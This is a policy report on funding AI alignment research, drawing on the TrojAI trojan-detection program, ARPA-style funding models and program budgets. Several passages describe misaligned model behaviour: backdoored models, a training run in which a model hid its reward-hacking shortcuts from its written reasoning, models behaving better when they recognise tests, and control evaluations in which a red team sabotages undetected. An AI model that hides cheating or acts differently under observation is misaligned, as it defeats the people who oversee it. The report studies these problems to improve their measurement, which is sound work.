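IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the program with the most thorough tests, TrojAI, which began in 2020 and aimed to detect trojans in models. Trojans, also called backdoors, are hidden behaviors that someone has trained into a model and that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. A model with a trojan passes ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger, so trojans are a fair stand-in for some alignment problems.

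*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes how the testers made the problem measurable. They trained 19,264 models for the program's rounds and put trojans in about half of them. In most rounds they divided the models into three sets. They published the first so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the second on a server at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score. They held back the third to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the second through repeated submissions.

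The hidden sets worked. In a 2021 round on image recognition, three submissions in a row from one team did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next version did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. The testers found no sign in that round that the teams they examined had tuned their detectors to the server's set.

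The scoring rule worked less well. A detector reported a probability that each model had a trojan, and the testers scored it by cross-entropy, which for each model is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 50% has an average score of 0.69, and the early rounds set the target at half of that, 0.345.

A made-up case shows the trouble. A detector judges ten models with 99% confidence and gets nine right.

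| Stated confidence | Penalty for each right answer | Penalty for the wrong answer | Average | Below 0.345? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.47 | No |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 | Yes |

In the TrojAI program, a detector could meet the target once its designers capped its confidence at 90%, even though its verdict on each model stayed the same. Teams quickly learned this and spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities. Well-calibrated confidence is useful, but the program's main aim was to find trojans. It eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

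Detectors that scored well did not always do well on slightly different trojans. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1. When the testers tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about the same as guessing. The perfect scores were already weak evidence, because the original test set also held only 12 models. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, the same kind of change lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

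How the testers planted a trojan mattered too. In the same language-model round, they ran a simple statistical test on the models' internal activity. Its average score was 0.998 when they had trained the bad response to come immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. A team that saw only the easier version would have thought the problem was solved.

TrojAI later asked teams to remove trojans as well as detect them, and scored the results on "fidelity". This is the share of the trojan's success rate that a repair eliminates, multiplied by the share of the model's ordinary performance that survives. A repair that halves the success rate and keeps 90% of performance scores 0.45. Multiplying the two makes sense because anyone can remove a trojan by ruining the model. One entry in a language-model round nearly did this. It left the trojans working about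 41% of the time, the lowest rate of any entry shown, but the repaired models scored about 25% on a four-choice test of general knowledge, roughly what guessing would score.

The best entry in the same leaderboard snapshot had a fidelity of 0.52, but that average included clean models, which got full marks for the trojan part of the score. An untouched clean model scores 1 and an untouched trojaned one scores 0. The leaderboard averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. In the best entry, the trojans still worked about two-thirds of the time.

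Reese and colleagues conclude that TrojAI achieved its core objectives, but this is not an independent verdict because the lead author managed the program. They also report that detectors that worked for images often failed on language, that nobody could guarantee a repair had removed a trojan completely, and that the methods were not ready for the largest language models. The program succeeded in developing detectors and measuring where they failed, but its scores do not measure whether it made any deployed system safer.

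### When the score improves and the problem gets worse

TrojAI's scores sometimes overstated progress. A measure can also improve while the underlying behavior deteriorates, as happened at Google.

When developers train a model on automatically graded tasks, the model may learn shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the checks but doesn't work. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and people can catch shortcuts because the reasoning often mentions them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%.

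Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), says that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures suggest that for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took about 126 at the end, and that the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

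This was one small run, not part of any released model, and the 26% is based on features that tend to accompany shortcuts, not on a confirmed count. Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the written reasoning. Talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first one. The first run would easily have met a funder's milestone of halving open discussion of cheating.

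The same doubt applies to reports of improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That may well be a real improvement, but testers have to check the models' solutions to find out. A test that relies on what models write about their own conduct would give the same result if they cheated just as often but disclosed it less.

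Scores can also rise because models have become more capable in general. For example, if a safety test includes questions about which of two drug doses would harm a patient, a newer model will score higher because it is better at medicine, even if nobody has done any safety research. A funder that compares this year's models with last year's will then credit its program with progress that came from the companies' ordinary work.

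A funder can check whether a safety test mostly reflects general ability by plotting safety scores against general ability scores across many models. If the two rise together, a project deserves credit only for the difference between its model's safety score and the usual score for models of the same ability. Suppose a team's model goes from 60 to 80 on a safety test over two years, but models of the same current ability score 78 without the team's method. The method has added at most 2 points. A simpler approach is to test one fixed model before and after applying the method. Testers should also run a general ability test both times to see how much the method raises general ability.

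Open Philanthropy tried to screen out this kind of progress in its call for proposals. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), its guide to the call's research areas, it asked for studies of cases where a model competently pursues a goal its developers had forbidden. It placed a low value on cases where the model is merely confused, because it expected those to disappear as models improved. The distinction is blurry, as Open Philanthropy acknowledges, but it directs money toward problems that greater capability may not solve.

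Models that recognize tests distort results in a different way. A model may behave better than usual if it identifies a situation as a likely safety test, and worse if it identifies it as a game or puzzle. Open Philanthropy had heard anecdotally that it is easier to get models to do harmful tasks when the tasks look fake, for example because they involve a "John Doe". Testers can run more and less realistic versions of the same task and report the difference in behavior. They can also look for misbehavior in records of real use.

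### Measures that are harder to pass by luck

Planting a flaw and asking a team to find it gives researchers a known right answer, which they otherwise lack. Open Philanthropy compares this to a challenge trial, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The approach has already driven progress, as researchers built backdoored models whose hidden behavior survived safety training, and others responded with methods that caught or removed some of those backdoors.

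Planted flaws can also be used to test interpretability methods. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 contest whose organizers put 16 trojans in an image classifier and kept four of them secret. Entrants had to use their methods to reconstruct the trojans' triggers as pictures. The organizers then showed the pictures to 100 people, who tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options. For the method that came second overall, 92% of people recognized the clownfish trigger, but only 5% recognized the wood grain trigger, which is worse than guessing. A funder learns much more from these two results than from a team's claim that its method makes triggers understandable.

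The weakness of testing with planted flaws is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. Many of the later TrojAI rounds, including all those on language models, started from public models that the testers then retrained, so a detector could look for what had changed since the original. A model that developed a bad tendency during its first training has no clean original to compare it with. Building good tests with planted flaws also takes a lot of work. The TrojAI team used 19,264 models and trained another 28,235 that either fell short of its accuracy standards or were surplus.

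Interpretability teams can register predictions of what a model will do before anyone runs the test, which prevents them from inventing an explanation afterward. Their predictions need to be compared with those of people who have no access to the model's internals, because people can often guess a model's behavior from its past answers. If the team's predictions are no more accurate, its theory of the internals has not helped it predict what the model will do.

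Predictions about training would be especially valuable, since they might have helped Google foresee what its penalty would do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. It aims to provide numbers for testing the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject. A later team could use such a framework to register a forecast before running the training.

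Replicating results on unseen models guards against methods that work only on the models they were developed on. NIST warned on the TrojAI leaderboard that a score applied only to that dataset and did not indicate a detector's general quality. When the testers ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, several that did well on their own round did poorly on the others. Detectors from one group of teams generalized better with each round, which the testers could see only because they had kept the old models. For alignment projects, the unseen models should include some that companies released after the research began.

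Independent adversarial testing goes further by giving someone a reason to make the method fail. For example, "unlearning" is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but a model that gives its developer no useful answer about making a pathogen may still contain the information. Open Philanthropy's guide called for a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to try to recover the deleted information with full access to the model's parameters but no access to the information itself. If the red team succeeds, the information was never removed. By this standard, the guide judged in 2025 that existing unlearning methods failed completely.

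The same approach can test safeguards against a disobedient model. In a control evaluation, a red team decides how the model will behave and tries to sabotage the work without getting caught. A blue team designs the monitoring and must still get useful work out of the model. The result depends on the red team's skill, so a funder should not let a research team choose its own red team.

Proof can replace testing where engineers can write down exactly what must never happen. For example, they can specify that an AI agent must not send data outside a certain network. DARPA wants AI Forge teams to work toward sandboxes that are provably secure by construction, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI program funds tools that produce software with proofs. But no one has written a comparable specification for honesty or good judgment. A proof also covers only the system that the specification describes, so an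 agent may still escape through a permission that the engineers forgot to include.

A program should also decide in advance which failures count as useful results. TrojAI's finding that methods for image models often failed on language models can save a later team a year of work. A failure is informative only if the team carried out the method competently and tested it on enough models that a real effect would have shown up. A team that ran out of time has learned little about its method. If a program counts only the thresholds that teams meet, its managers will be tempted to set easy ones.

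### Turning "understanding" into milestones

Suppose a government wants to fund a team that promises to "understand a model's internal reasoning". This promise is too vague for anyone to tell whether the team has failed. A testable version is that the team can identify what influenced a model's answer even when the model's written reasoning leaves it out. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real program should first try existing methods on a small set of models to find a target that is ambitious but reachable.

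| Date | Task | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | An outside evaluator trains 40 versions of an open-weight model. In 20 of them, a hidden influence affects the answers but never appears in the written reasoning. For each version, the team picks one of eight possible influences or "none". | Names the right influence in at least 14 of the 20 altered versions, with at most 2 false alarms among the others |
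| Month 12 | The team registers 400 predictions about whether suppressing a certain internal mechanism will change the model's answer to a certain question. | At least 80% correct, and at least 10 percentage points better than a comparison team |
| Month 20 | A red team that knows the method hides influences in 20 of 40 versions of a model from a different developer. The researchers have four weeks. | Names at least 12 of the 20, with at most 3 false alarms |

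The comparison team works for the same number of hours on the same models, but can only ask them questions. In months 6 and 20, the funded team must name at least four more influences on the models' answers than the comparison team does. One such influence might be a tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, which someone could discover by asking enough questions. Without the comparison, the funder might pay for interpretability and get results that questioning alone could have produced.

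A team could still meet each threshold without understanding much:

- **Month 6, comparing with the original.** The team checks which parameters differ from the public version of the model. The evaluator can make this harder by retraining the 20 clean versions too, on harmless material.
- **Month 6, detecting the method of planting.** If the evaluator trained in every influence the same way, the team may recognize traces of that training rather than the influence. Using several methods reduces the risk.
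- **Month 12, betting on no change.** If suppressing a mechanism leaves 85% of answers the same, a team that always predicts "no change" will be 85% correct. The evaluator should run the cases privately beforehand and choose an equal number of each outcome.
- **Month 12, breaking the model.** Suppressing a large enough part of a model will change almost any answer. The evaluator should suppress random parts of the same size and exclude questions whose answers change anyway.
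- **Month 20, a familiar model.** The new model may be a close relative of the old one, for example because its developer trained it on the old one's outputs. The evaluator should check this before choosing it.
- **Month 20, a friendly red team.** Attackers who hope to work with the researchers later may not try very hard. The funder can pay them for each influence that the researchers miss.

The same go/no-go rule applies at months 6 and 12. If the team meets the threshold and beats the comparison team by the required margin, the project continues. If the team achieves the margin but misses the threshold, it gets three more months and one more attempt, on new models or questions. If it misses the margin, the project stops, and the team publishes its results along with the test models so that others can try them. The month 20 result decides whether the method gets follow-on funding. The program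 manager and evaluator may revise a badly chosen threshold, but only before anyone has seen the results it will apply to.

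## Choosing a funding method for each problem

A government that funds AI safety research should choose a method for each problem instead of one for the whole program, because researchers can promise results by a deadline on only some problems. An interpretability team can promise to name 14 of 20 hidden influences by month 6, and a program manager can stop the project if the team falls short, but a mathematician working on alignment theory can't sensibly promise a theorem on that schedule.

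### When the ARPA model fits

Azoulay and colleagues propose three conditions for using the ARPA model:

- **A mission with trackable goals.** The research serves a practical purpose, and the funder can state its goals and sub-goals as numbers. The manager starts from the technology people want and works backward to the research it needs. High-energy physics fails this condition because physicists do it without a practical use in mind.
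- **A young technology with room to improve.** Performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve as researchers put in more effort, with slow gains at first, then fast ones, then slow ones again. The ARPA model suits the start of the curve, when a concept exists but few people have explored it.
- **Obstacles between research and use.** Energy startups need a lot of capital to demonstrate a technology, and they compete with established suppliers as soon as they enter the market. Drug startups have an easier path. They take a compound through early trials and then sell to a larger company, so an ARPA-style agency would have less to add.

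These conditions are a judgment based mostly on DARPA and ARPA-E. Azoulay and colleagues did not test whether programs that meet them do better than programs that don't.

Alignment as a whole fails the first condition because "make AI systems act as intended" is as hard to measure as understanding of the brain, the goal that Azoulay and colleagues warn about. But unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, researchers can copy an artificial network, read every parameter, switch off any part and ask it the same question a thousand times. They can therefore test an explanation of the network by checking its predictions, so the warning applies much less to specific predictions than to "understanding" as a stated goal.

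However, because the ARPA model requires measurable goals, a funder that used only that model would drift toward the parts of alignment that can already be measured. It might end up with a lot of verified software and few ideas about how to make a model honest.

Most alignment techniques are young enough to meet the second condition but, unlike with batteries, a new kind of AI model can send a technique back to the start of its curve. Obstacles to use vary more across techniques and are greatest for those that delay a release or expose a flaw.

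### Four kinds of work

The last column of this table rates how well the available studies support the choice of method.

| Work | Trackable goals? | Obstacles to use | Method | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of alignment | Rarely | High, since nobody buys it | Long peer-reviewed grants | Weak |
| Interpretability | Yes, if stated as predictions | Companies hold the best models | Managed program, plus grants for new approaches | Weak to moderate |
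| Tests of dangerous behavior | Yes, where organizers know the answers | Companies gain little from bad results | Grants to build tests, then a contest | Moderate |
| Formally verified software | Yes | Falling as investors arrive | Managed program | Moderate |

Theorists ask questions such as how far a weak supervisor can check the work of a stronger system. The Alignment Project invited a good deal of theoretical work. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the project's priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory, computational complexity and economics. Long grants suit theoretical work because a theorist often has to abandon a question halfway through. The evidence for them is weak, however, because the best study of flexible funding followed elite biomedical scientists, and its results may reflect the funder's skill in choosing them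 rather than the funding itself. Many medium-sized grants are also safer than a few large ones because panels are poor at ranking good proposals against each other.

A prize would become the better choice if theorists reduced a question to a precise statement whose proof a computer could check, because entering would cost little and judging would be nearly automatic. But if the funder chose the statement badly, it would pay for a correct proof of something useless. ARIA expects AI systems to take over much of the search for proofs, which would leave people with the harder job of deciding what to prove.

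Interpretability can meet the first condition if the funder words the goal carefully. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* reports that AI Forge requires researchers to predict emerging failures and establish what caused them. A manager needs goals like these, which a team can fail to meet. DARPA plans to fund the work as university-led projects of up to a year. A forum of companies, universities and government bodies will choose and manage the projects, so AI Forge gives a program manager's powers to a group.

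The case for a managed program rests on two findings from other programs. ARPA-E's managers could overrule reviewers without a drastic drop in short-term results, and TrojAI's testers built large sets of models with known answers. Neither shows that managers get better interpretability research than grant panels do, so some of the money should go to grants for approaches that nobody yet knows how to test. If methods that find planted flaws keep missing natural ones, a manager's scores will be misleading and the funder should move more money to grants.

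A funder has to pay for a test of dangerous behavior before it can pay for results on that test, and grants suit the first step. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research center, has a two-year British grant that pays five full-time researchers to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. Organizers need to know this before they run a contest, because entrants could otherwise win with a method that works only on obvious tests.

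Once organizers have models whose hidden behavior they know, they can run a contest instead of guessing which team will do best. The AI Cyber Challenge and TrojAI, a managed program that ran much like a contest, are close precedents because both involved AI and hidden answers. Neither had a comparison group, so nobody knows what grants would have achieved. If models learned to recognize the tests within months, the funder would do better to pay a permanent team to keep writing new ones than to run a contest.

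Formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, fits the ARPA model best. A manager can track which properties a team has proved, for how much code and at what cost, and can hire attackers to test the result. DARPA's HACMS program is a precedent. Its verified components, which included the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, according to ARIA. The technology has plenty of room to improve because the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI agents will change that. ARIA is not a neutral judge of HACMS, because it has named Kathleen Fisher, who led the program, as its next chief executive (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

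Private money is weakening the case for public funding here. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes a London startup that raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* reports a much larger round. If it is right, one new company has raised nearly as much as ARIA's whole £59 million program. Investors will mostly want proofs they can sell, so public money could concentrate on open-source tools and on infrastructure whose operators can't pay much, such as local water systems. ARIA already makes its tools open source by default, though it has not settled who will maintain them after the program ends in 2027.

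### How tightly to specify a call

Whichever method it uses, a funder must decide how precisely to specify the solution it wants. The best evidence on this choice comes from the US Air Force, which in 2018 began running two kinds of competition for small businesses side by side. In conventional competitions, the Air Force named the product it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In open competitions, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

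*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards. It used a regression discontinuity around the funding cutoff to separate the effect of an award from the quality of the winners.

The Air Force had three evaluators score each proposal separately, ranked the proposals by total score, and funded them in order until the money ran out. Companies just above the cutoff were probably about as good as those just below it. If 10% of the companies just below the cutoff later win a military contract, and 21% of those just above it do, then the award itself presumably raised the chance by 11 percentage points.

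This reasoning fails if evaluators can lift a favored company above the cutoff. That would have been difficult because no evaluator controlled the total score. The researchers also found no suspicious crowding just above the cutoff. Their main estimates use the whole ranking, with more weight on companies near the cutoff. Using only the two ranks on each side gave similar results.

| | Open award | Conventional award |
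|---|---|---|
| Typical size and length | $50,000 for 3 months | $150,000 for 9 months |
| Chance of a later military contract outside the scheme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant change |
| Chance of later venture capital | Up 12 points | No significant change |
| Chance of a later patent | Up 8.9 points | No gain, possibly a fall |
| Chance of another award from the scheme | No change | Probably up |

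The conventional awards were three times as large, but they seem to have increased only the chance of winning more of the same awards, which Howell and colleagues call lock-in. They also caution that the estimate for military contracts has a wide margin of error, so the effect is probably positive but could be far from 11.4 points. One of the four researchers, Jason Rathje, works for the Air Force.

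Among open applicants, 9.7% already had venture capital, compared with 2.3% of conventional applicants. To check whether differences between applicants explained the result, Howell and colleagues studied 507 companies that had first applied to a conventional competition and later to an open one. Among these companies, winning an open award raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was no longer clear after adjusting for age, size and technology. Within the conventional scheme, winners of the less specific competitions also did better on patents. Openness therefore seems to matter for contracts and patents whichever companies apply, while the venture capital result may depend more on which companies the call attracts.

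Howell and colleagues think open awards work because companies know of useful technologies that the military has not considered. A small award also lets a company show investors that the military, a huge potential customer, is interested. Anduril, a defense startup, won its first US government contract through an open award in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. Anduril might have succeeded without the award, but its growth shows how the process is supposed to work.

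Most alignment researchers have no customer like the US Department of Defense, which funds more research than any other organization in the world and may place far larger orders with companies that prove themselves. A professor who proves a theorem about supervising AI has nothing to sell, and a graduate student may find a flaw in a company's model that the company does not welcome. The study's measures would miss good work by either of them. Startups that sell monitoring or verification tools are closer to the Air Force case.

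The advantage of hearing about tools the funder doesn't know exist probably does carry over. An economist or a physicist may have a method that would help with alignment, but a call that specifies a different technique won't reach them.

The study's findings are compatible with numerical targets, because the Air Force's conventional calls specified a product, while ARPA-E's battery targets specified only a result. The Department of Energy's awards for small businesses fall in between, with topics as broad as "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies", and an earlier study by Howell found that these awards had strong positive effects. An alignment funder could likewise ask for a way to find hidden influences on a model's answers, state how it will score the results, and let applicants choose the technique.

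### Mixed designs

Funders differ in who comes up with the ideas and who controls the work, which Azoulay and colleagues treat as separate choices. The Gates Foundation sets a mission, as an ARPA-style agency does, but leaves researchers free to explore. Venture capital firms take other people's ideas and get involved in carrying them out. An alignment program can use several of these arrangements, at once or in sequence.

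An open call can supply ideas for a focused program. ARPA-E runs an open call every three years (Bennet, 2026, *ARPA-E Acting Director Jennifer Gerbi Discusses High-Risk, High-Reward Investments*). An alignment funder could start with an open call, look for a problem that several strong applicants are working on in different ways, and hire a manager to build a program around it. New teams should be able to compete for funding from that program, or it will only extend the first round's grants.

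Three years between funding calls is too long when AI changes so quickly. ARIA accepts proposals for its verified software work at any time and reviews them every quarter. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* describes initial awards of up to £500,000 for speculative research outside its programs. ARIA recently made eleven of these awards to projects on verifying physical objects and machines, hoping to start a new field.

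Small pilots let a funder try many ideas before making large awards, but they help only if their results are informative. Suppose a funder has £21 million and one in ten proposed ideas is good, but reviewers can't tell which. It could make 21 awards of £1 million and expect to fund about two good ideas. Or it could run 60 pilots at £150,000 each, then give another £1 million to each of the 12 with the best results. About six of the 60 ideas would be good.

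| What the pilots reveal | Good ideas among the 12 that continue |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 |
| Enough to pick out half of the good ideas | 3 |
| Enough to pick out two-thirds of the good ideas | 4 |

Funders do better to skip pilots that are uninformative. A team that verifies software can learn a lot in eight weeks, the length of ARIA's work cycles. DARPA has funded alignment pilots of only two weeks. A theorist may have nothing to show after two weeks or eight. Pilots should therefore go mostly to experimental work, and theory should be funded separately so that it doesn't have to compete on early results.

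In the Air Force study, Howell and colleagues found no effect from winning the larger second-stage award, which averaged about $830,000. They suggest that the prospect of that money may have helped make the first award effective by encouraging companies and investors to commit early.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to one nonprofit for machine learning research, and first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. It canceled the award shortly before applications closed. The program director had come to expect that frontier models would soon have many of the needed capabilities anyway, and thought it likely that no team would win. Funding proposals first kept the £18 million free for other work, but the teams had already spent those months on them. If ARIA had asked for a small working result instead of full proposals, each team would have had something to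 use or publish.

A program can also fund rival teams on the same problem. If each team independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% with three teams and 67% with five. If all five rely on the same technique, the chance stays close to 20%, so rival teams are worth paying for when they use different approaches. Funding rivals also helps the manager judge progress. A team that misses a target the others meet probably has a problem of its own, but if every team misses the target, it may have been unreasonable.

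### An illustrative budget

The budget below shows how a government might divide £100 million over four years. Spending would average £25 million a year, close to the size of the Alignment Project's first round. The last column shows how the same £100 million might be divided if the funder believes it needs useful results within two years.

| Use of the money | Size of each award | Results can take four years | Results needed within two years |
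|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: peer-reviewed grants | £500,000 | 40 awards, £20m | 16 awards, £8m |
| Open call: pilots on any topic | £150,000 | 60 awards, £9m | 80 awards, £12m |
| Follow-on awards for the best pilots | £1m | 12 awards, £12m | 18 awards, £18m |
| Interpretability: managed program | £2m | 8 awards, £16m | 7 awards, £14m |
| Tests of dangerous behavior: grants to build them | £1m | 4 awards, £4m | 10 awards, £10m |
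| Tests of dangerous behavior: contest | Varies | 1 contest, £10m | 1 contest, £10m |
| Verified software: managed program | £2m | 6 awards, £12m | 8 awards, £16m |
| Staff and outside evaluators | | £7m | £7m |
| Reserve | | £10m | £5m |
| Total | | £100m | £100m |

In the four-year plan, theory gets the largest share because companies are least likely to pay for it. The eight interpretability teams should use several different approaches, and their awards are somewhat smaller than the $3 million a typical ARPA-E team might receive. The verified software program is fairly small because ARIA and private investors already fund similar work. One of its six awards goes to a red team that attacks the work of the other five. The contest money covers £3 million in prizes, £250,000 in advance for each of 12 teams, and £4 million to build the hidden test models and judge the entries.

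The pilots and theory grants should open first, so that research can start while the program managers design their programs. If the managers took 18 months, as some at ARPA-E do, their teams would have little more than two years left after signing contracts. Limiting the design period to nine months would give the teams more time, but the managers would have less time to check that the targets are sensible.

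The reserve is for pilots that go better than expected and for surprises such as a new kind of model that makes an existing test useless. The funder should commit it by about month 30, while there is still time for a worthwhile project.

A two-year deadline cuts theory funding the most, from £20 million to £8 million, because few new theorems would be ready to apply in time. That money goes to research with quick feedback instead. ARIA gave a similar reason in 2025 for turning toward software and cybersecurity. It expected AI to change society sooner, and information technology shows results faster than other fields. Managers would have no time for a long design phase, so they would have to adapt targets and test models from earlier programs such as TrojAI. The reserve shrinks because money held back past the first year would arrive too late to help.

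Almost every award would have to start within nine months, which would roughly double annual spending to £50 million. The field may not have enough capable teams to use that much. The Alignment Project rejected more than 700 applications, but nobody outside the fund knows how many deserved money. The shorter deadline also increases the risk of funding work that AI companies are about to produce anyway, as ARIA nearly did with its £18 million. Before each award, the manager should ask whether the next generation of models would make the work unnecessary.

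A funder that can't decide between the two plans can start by committing the money common to both. This is the smaller figure in each row, excluding the reserve, and totals £76 million. The other £24 million would go mostly to theory and the reserve under the four-year plan, and mostly to follow-on awards, new tests and verified software under the two-year plan. The funder should choose between the plans within the first year, before the two-year option expires.

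## Staffing the program, steering projects and stopping them

Whichever plan it chooses, a funder needs managers who can recognize a failing project, stop it and move the money to better work. They need the legal authority to do this, and the funder has to find people who will use it well. AI also changes so quickly that even a well-run project can lose its purpose before it ends, as the managers of a British program found in 2025.

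### The powers a manager needs

ARPA-E can appoint up to 120 people without following civil service rules, according to a summary of its statute in PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*. Azoulay and colleagues write that DARPA managers often approach talented young researchers they meet through their work and encourage them to apply. This works only if the agency can make an offer before the candidate takes another job.

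Managers also need flexible contracts. Standard government grants and contracts have fixed terms on matters such as intellectual property. Some American agencies can instead negotiate their own terms through "other transaction" agreements, but the Department of Energy rarely does. EFI Foundation's *Untapped Benefits of DOE’s Other Transaction Authority* (2026) counts 19 such agreements among the 16,666 awards the department has made since fiscal year 2017. Cost sharing may be one deterrent. In 2017 the National Academies reported that ARPA-E typically required teams to pay half of a project's cost under these agreements, compared with 5% to 20% under an ordinary grant. Universities can rarely pay half the cost of safety research that nobody will buy, so an alignment funder should offer flexible terms without requiring such a large contribution.

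ARPA-E's managers can recommend changing or ending a project, under the law reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), and the agency's director decides. Stopping a project helps most if the program can keep the money, as DARPA could in the 1960s, when it was able to carry uncommitted funds into the following year. A manager who must return leftover money at the end of the year has little reason to stop a weak project in the final months.

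### Recruiting from a small field

ARPA-E finds its program managers mainly by word of mouth. The National Academies studied 32 of them, all with doctorates in science or engineering. About a third had worked only in industry, slightly fewer only in universities, and the rest in both. Many said they joined for the chance to work on unusual technology with a large budget. They could back about 20 projects at a time at ARPA-E, whereas they might have backed two or three at a big company or venture capital firm. They also found the fixed term motivating.

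An alignment program can't offer quite the same bargain, because a researcher at a frontier AI company may already have more computing power than a public program could provide. Leading AI companies also pay senior researchers several times the most that ARPA-E offers its program directors. ARPA-E's job advertisement, *Program Director*, caps pay at Level II of the federal Executive Schedule, which was about $226,000 in 2025.

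Paying managers more would cost little compared with the money they control. In a £100 million program with four managers, an extra £200,000 a year for each would cost £3.2 million over four years. The program would break even if better managers made the remaining money about 3.3% more productive. The harder obstacle is political, since each manager would then earn more than the prime minister.

A program that doesn't offer higher pay has to recruit people who want something companies don't offer, such as the freedom to support rival approaches and publish unflattering results. ARPA-E can take on staff from universities, national laboratories and nonprofits for up to four years under a federal exchange scheme, so a professor can join without giving up a permanent post. The scheme does not cover companies, where many alignment specialists work. A program could also approach people who have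 left those companies, or experts in computer security and software verification who are willing to learn about alignment.

Even an agency with a strong reputation has to work at recruitment. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) summarizes the National Academies' second review of ARPA-E. The reviewers found that hiring had shifted toward people late in their careers or from national laboratories, and that a large majority of managers had never worked at a startup. They recommended actively seeking a wider range of people. Word of mouth may have contributed to the shift, since people tend to recommend others like themselves. In alignment, where many researchers trained at the same few organizations, hiring by word of mouth could produce a team of managers who all favor one approach.

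Short terms for program managers seem to do less harm than one might expect. About 70% of the ARPA-E projects in the National Academies' first review changed manager at least once. These projects were no more likely than the others to end early or finish with a bad rating, and they were more likely to lead to a patent application. The analysis adjusted for the type of organization and for each project's initial budget and planned length, but projects that ran longer than planned had more time to change managers and file patents, which may explain the patent result. ARPA-E also uses technical contractors to smooth the handover when a manager leaves.

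### Conflicts of interest

In such a small field, a qualified manager has probably worked with some of the applicants and may want a job with one of them later. A program that excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant would have few candidates left who understood the research. ARPA-E requires background checks and financial disclosure.

The National Academies appointed two people with conflicts of interest to the committee for their second ARPA-E review. One was a battery expert who advised a firm that invests in clean energy startups, and the other was a national laboratory manager whose staff had ARPA-E funding. The Academies' policy allows such appointments only if the conflict is unavoidable and the Academies disclose it publicly. In both cases they published their reasons and said they could not find anyone else available with the same expertise and no conflict.

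Disclosure protects less against a program manager's conflicts, because a manager has no fellow committee members to outvote them. An alignment program could add rules like these:

| Conflict | Rule |
|---|---|
| The manager owns shares in an AI company | Sell them before starting, or take no part in work that tests that company's models |
| A recent employer, co-author or close friend applies | Another manager decides, and the program discloses the connection |
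| The manager may want to join a funded team | Wait a year after leaving before joining any team the manager funded |

Owning shares in AI companies is probably the most serious conflict of interest, because these companies often pay researchers partly in stock, which can be worth far more than a public salary. A one-year ban on working anywhere in the AI industry after leaving the program would be easier to enforce than a ban limited to funded teams. But it would drive away many good candidates, who would have to go another year without company pay after their years in the program.

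### Discretion and accountability

Officials can also use the power to stop projects for political ends. In April 2026 the Department of Energy told Congress that it had reviewed 2,271 projects and would keep or modify 1,951. These were worth $23.9 billion and included ARPA-E awards, according to Clean Air Task Force's *Continued uncertainty* (2026). Boyea, Daly and colleagues, in *What Exactly Does “Rescoping” Mean?*, report that more than 300 projects remained terminated and that the department had asked some of the surviving teams to fit their plans to the administration's priorities, which could mean removing references to diversity or cutting work on solar power. Three of the four writers used to work at the department.

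An alignment program could come under similar pressure if a project embarrassed a company that the government was courting. Interference is harder if every termination requires a written technical reason that refers to the project's milestones and the team can ask the agency's director to review the decision. Ministers would still set the program's total budget.

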